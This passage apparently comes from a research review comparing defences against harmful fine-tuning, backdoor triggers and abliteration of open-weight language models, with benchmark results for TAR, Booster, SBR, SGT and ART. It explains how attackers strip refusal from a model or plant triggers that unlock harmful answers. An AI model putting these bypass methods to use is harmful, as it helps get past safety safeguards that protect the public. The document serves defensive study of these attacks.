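Limiting how much fine-tuning could change the start of an answer blocked most attacks of both kinds on Llama-2 and Gemma. This worked only because the researchers ran the fine-tuning themselves, and someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the model without the limit.

Hossain and colleagues sort defences by whether they act before release, during fine-tuning or afterwards. Defences that act during or after fine-tuning need someone who controls the process, such as a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. Developers who publish weights can't control how others fine-tune them, so they have to build any safeguard into the model before release. The safeguard also has to be tamper-resistant, meaning that it survives deliberate changes to the weights or activations.

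### Building resistance in before release

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) trains a model against simulated attacks. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, measures how harmful the copy becomes, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. If $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $A$, the objective is roughly

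$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{A}\left[L_{\text{harm}}(A(\theta))\right]+\lambda\, L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

The first term is high when the attacked copy is more likely to give harmful answers than refusals. The second is high when the original model loses ordinary skills, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Booster uses a cheaper simulation of a single training step. Let $h(\theta)$ be the model's loss on harmful answers, which an attacker wants to reduce. Booster adds a penalty for the amount by which one harmful step of size $\alpha$ would reduce it:

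$$h(\theta)-h\left(\theta-\alpha\nabla h(\theta)\right)\approx\alpha\lVert\nabla h(\theta)\rVert^2$$

A small penalty means the harmful loss is nearly flat around the released weights. In a hypothetical case, one step would normally lower the loss by 0.5, and Booster cuts this to 0.05. The attacker then needs ten steps to lower the loss by 0.5, provided it stays that flat. Booster controls the slope only near the starting point, so a long attack may reach weights where the slope is steep again.

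Other safeguards change the model's internal representations. Circuit breakers disrupt the activations that lead to harmful answers. CRL (contrastive representation learning) extends this idea by pushing the representations of different harmful prompts close together, so that the model can't distinguish them well enough to answer any of them in detail. Fine-tuning is a harder test than the prompt and activation attacks CRL was designed to resist.

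### TamperBench's results

Each of the 21 models in TamperBench's main comparison reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under the attack that was most effective against it. These models include the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which use defenses such as TAR, circuit breakers and CRL.

CRL lowered the average score after benign fine-tuning but did not change the average after malicious attacks. In an earlier abstract, Hossain and colleagues called this defence Triplet and described it as a leading one. They dropped that claim in the 2026 version.

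TAR did better, lowering the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. After malicious attacks, the TAR-protected model still refused 38 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with 10 percent for the undefended model. An attacker would therefore have to search harder for an attack that works, but could still find one.

The TAR model scored about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from formatting, because the TAR model often failed to give the letter of its answer. When a language model graded the answers for substance, the score rose to 24 percent, which is still a large loss. Few developers would release a model damaged this much. The damage also makes the 0.76 harder to interpret. The limit on lost ability was relative to each model's own starting score, so an attacked TAR model could meet it and comply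 with requests while having little knowledge to answer them with.

Hossain and colleagues also built their own versions of seven defences and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Booster, CRL and two others left the average malicious score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their version of TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

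Two more defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 percent, and the average malicious score was still at least 0.70. These results may understate CTRL, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without CTRL's rewriting, damaged the model just as badly. The data or training settings probably caused the damage.

A defence can also look weak because its designers expected a milder attack. To test this, the researchers limited the length of the attack and the amount of harmful data, then searched for the best settings for Booster and a version of TAR. The tuned Booster cut the weakened attack's score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The tuned version of TAR cut the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers searched again for the best weakened attack after tuning each defence, so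 these gains don't depend on the attacker using a fixed recipe.

Under the full-strength attack, every combination of model and defence scored at least 0.82, tuned or not. The defences slow an attack, but anyone who has the weights can train for longer. Casper and colleagues found that defence papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, while the best result in independent tests was several hundred.

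### Whether safeguards favour one style

The training objectives of TAR and Booster contain no trigger, so their protection may not carry over to requests that contain one. TamperBench is a poor test of whether it does, because its summary scores average over seven malicious attacks and only one of them is a backdoor attack. A defence that lowered only the backdoor attack's score, by 0.28, would move the average by 0.04. The summaries are therefore not evidence that any defence stops one style better than the other.

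The deeper safety training that Qi, Panda and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat is more informative because a developer could apply it before release. This training weakened the trigger-free attack much more than the backdoor attack.

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) propose a newer defence, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), in *Safety Anchor*. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and measured the percentage of responses that a moderation model classed as harmful. The trigger-free figures below come from their main experiment, in which the model also learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

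| Defence | When it acts | Trigger-free attack | Backdoor, trigger absent | Backdoor, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8 | 3.2 | 65.7 |
| Vaccine | Before fine-tuning | 61.4 | 2.3 | 67.2 |
| Booster | Before fine-tuning | 59.8 | 1.6 | 63.2 |
| Lisa | During fine-tuning | 52.5 | 2.1 | 31.4 |
| DeepAlign | During fine-tuning | 25.9 | 2.7 | 16.9 |
| SBR | During fine-tuning | 5.8 | 1.8 | 4.7 |

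Lisa, which keeps the weights close to their starting values, halved the backdoor's effect but reduced the trigger-free attack's effect by less than a quarter. DeepAlign, which limits changes to an answer's opening, also worked somewhat better against the backdoor than against the trigger-free attack. Booster and Vaccine were slightly less effective against the backdoor, but neither did much to stop either attack. The two experiments may differ in more than the trigger, so the small gaps are weak evidence that the trigger itself made a difference.

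The timing of the defence matters much more than the style of attack. Of the defences tested, only Booster and Vaccine could be applied by a developer before publishing the weights, and they left at least 59 percent of responses harmful under both styles. Every defence that worked required the defender to control the fine-tuning.

A tester without the trigger could easily mistake a useless defence for an effective one, because even the undefended backdoored model gave harmful responses to only 3.2 percent of requests that lacked the trigger. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) reports the same pattern for a different backdoor whose triggers depend on meaning. Harm was negligible without the trigger and rose sharply with it under every existing defence the paper compared.

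### How SBR works, and who can use it

SBR acts on the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which a model computes its next token. Before fine-tuning, the provider records this state for a few harmful requests, called anchors, that the model refuses. During fine-tuning, SBR adds a penalty for moving away from the recorded states:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert h_{\theta}(x_k)-h_{\text{ref}}(x_k)\right\rVert^2$$

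Here $x_k$ is one of the $K$ anchors, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is its recorded state and $h_\theta$ is its state in the model being trained. The state is recorded at the last token of the request, so it determines how the answer begins. SBR's success is therefore consistent with the explanation that refusal depends heavily on an answer's first few tokens.

Lu and colleagues argue that defences outside the final layer fail because a large model has many ways to produce the same behaviour. In one experiment, they held the weights at a nearly constant distance from the original model, but harmful responses still rose from 8 to 73 percent during training. Applying SBR's penalty to an earlier layer left more than half of the responses harmful, because later layers could undo its effect. No later layer can undo the penalty when it is applied to the final layer, and a single anchor there was enough to reduce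 harmful responses to about 6 percent.

The reason SBR stops backdoors is less obvious. The anchors are ordinary harmful requests, which a backdoored model refuses anyway, so the model could in principle keep their states unchanged and still comply when the trigger is present. Lu and colleagues found that the final states of harmful requests lie close together, and they suggest that holding one in place also holds the nearby ones. That should protect against a triggered request only if the trigger leaves its state close to the others. A tougher test would use a backdoor trained to move the states of triggered requests away from those of other harmful requests.

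Whether SBR stops either style of attack has little practical importance for open-weight models, because SBR assumes that the provider runs the fine-tuning and adds the penalty. Someone with a private copy of the weights would train on $L_{\text{task}}$ alone.

### Safeguards with a trigger of their own

Some defenders use triggers themselves, to make a model refuse harmful requests. BackdoorAlign, a 2024 method, is designed for fine-tuning services. The provider adds safety examples to the customer's data, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. A secret text precedes the request in each example, and once the model is in use, the provider puts the same text before every prompt. This should make the model refuse harmful requests even if the customer's data have taught it to comply with them when the secret text is absent.

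BackdoorAlign works only if the provider controls the training, controls every prompt and keeps secret the text that activates the safeguard. A provider that publishes the weights loses control of both training and prompts. Anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it without the safety examples, and can run it without the secret text, which leaves the safeguard inactive. Even if the provider keeps control, an attacker could add their own trigger. A request could then contain one signal to refuse and another to comply, and the design doesn't guarantee which one the model would follow.

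*SGT* (Safety Guidance Trigger; Shin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to open weights. The developer searches for a trigger that steers the model toward safe responses, then trains the model so that its internal features match the ones the trigger produces. The released model should then behave as if the trigger were always present, so nobody has to add it to the prompt. The developer needs to control only the training before release.

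Shin and colleagues report that attackers need significantly more data to break SGT than to break an undefended model. That would help against someone with few harmful examples, but not much against an attacker with a large collection. TamperBench's results are a reason to wait for an independent test with a wide search over attacks. The data requirement also doesn't show that SGT resists backdoors, which would require separate measurements with the trigger present and absent.

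### Attacks that need no training

TAR, Booster and SGT all aim to make harmful fine-tuning harder, but an attacker can weaken refusal without fine-tuning. Abliteration cancels the internal direction that carries refusal, so the edited model refuses less on ordinary requests, with no trigger needed.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried abliteration on two safeguards, TAR and SEAM. SEAM trains the model so that updates toward harmful answers also damage its ordinary abilities. Abliteration involves no such updates, so it doesn't cause this damage.

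The researchers edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 96 different ways and counted an attack as successful if any edited version answered the request. They also measured the success of a single edit, chosen for its performance on separate prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests answered on three public test sets.

| Test set and safeguard | No attack | One edit | Any of 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
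| BeaverTails, none | 13 | not reported | 85 |
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2 | 58 | 73 |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5 | 6 | 26 |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0 | 84 | 96 |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4 | 30 | 62 or 68 |
| HarmBench, SEAM | 1 | 8 | 93 |
| HarmBench, TAR | 29 | 40 | 33 or 77 |

The paper gives two conflicting results for TAR on AdvBench and HarmBench. A single edit can't succeed more often than the best of 96 edits, so the 33 percent figure either is an error or comes from a different run.

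Counting the best of 96 attempts makes abliteration look stronger than it would in a single try. It also gives the judge 96 chances to misclassify a refusal as a harmful answer, while the unattacked models had only one attempt each. The single-edit results avoid this problem. In those results, SEAM failed badly on two of the three test sets, whereas TAR resisted the attack almost completely on BeaverTails and partly on the others.

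TAR's resistance again came with a loss of ability, as it scored 47.4 percent on MMLU, compared with 68.0 percent for the undefended model. Abliteration itself caused little further loss, changing each of the three models' MMLU scores by 1.5 points or less.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* finds a similar weakness in three other models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard and one trained for safety from pretraining onward. Harmful responses rose substantially when the researchers removed refusal inside the model or combined a malicious system prompt with a compliant start to the model's answer. With methods like these, a private owner of the weights may not need either trigger-based or trigger-free fine-tuning.

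### Abliteration-Resistant Tuning

Kuo and colleagues propose Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART), which applies TAR's approach to abliteration. ART simulates abliteration during training, then adjusts the original weights so that the abliterated model becomes worse at producing harmful answers. Developers can use it alone or on top of another safeguard.

On Gemma-3-1B, ART alone lowered abliteration's success rate on BeaverTails from 93 to 49 percent. Adding ART to SEAM lowered the rate from 80 to 64 percent, and adding it to TAR lowered it from 76 to 55 percent. Despite these gains, abliteration remained a serious attack, succeeding on about half of requests or more. ART alone also made the model refuse 11 percent of harmless requests, up from none. Oddly, adding it to TAR reduced such refusals from 13.5 to 5 percent.

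A safeguard trained against one kind of tampering seems to give limited protection against others. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ART lowered abliteration's success rate by 34 percentage points but left the success rate of harmful fine-tuning unchanged. Combining TAR and ART worked best overall, but harmful fine-tuning still succeeded on 43 percent of requests and abliteration on 67 percent. A safeguard tested only on trigger-free attacks therefore may not stop a backdoor.

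### Removing knowledge instead of protecting refusal

Every safeguard discussed so far is meant to keep a model from using what it has learned. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data is meant to keep the model from learning it in the first place. Hossain and colleagues call such approaches ignorance-based and leave them out of their experiments.

If filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model, the style of attack should matter much less. Trigger-based attacks, trigger-free attacks and abliteration can all make a model answer harmful requests, but none of them supplies facts that the model lacks. Because StrongREJECT can give high scores to fluent but wrong answers, evaluators would have to test for the dangerous knowledge directly.

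An attacker who has the material that was filtered out can train the model on it or include it in a prompt. Filtering also suits specialised knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, much better than it suits fraud or harassment, which draw on the same general writing ability as ordinary work. A developer still depends on refusal for those uses.
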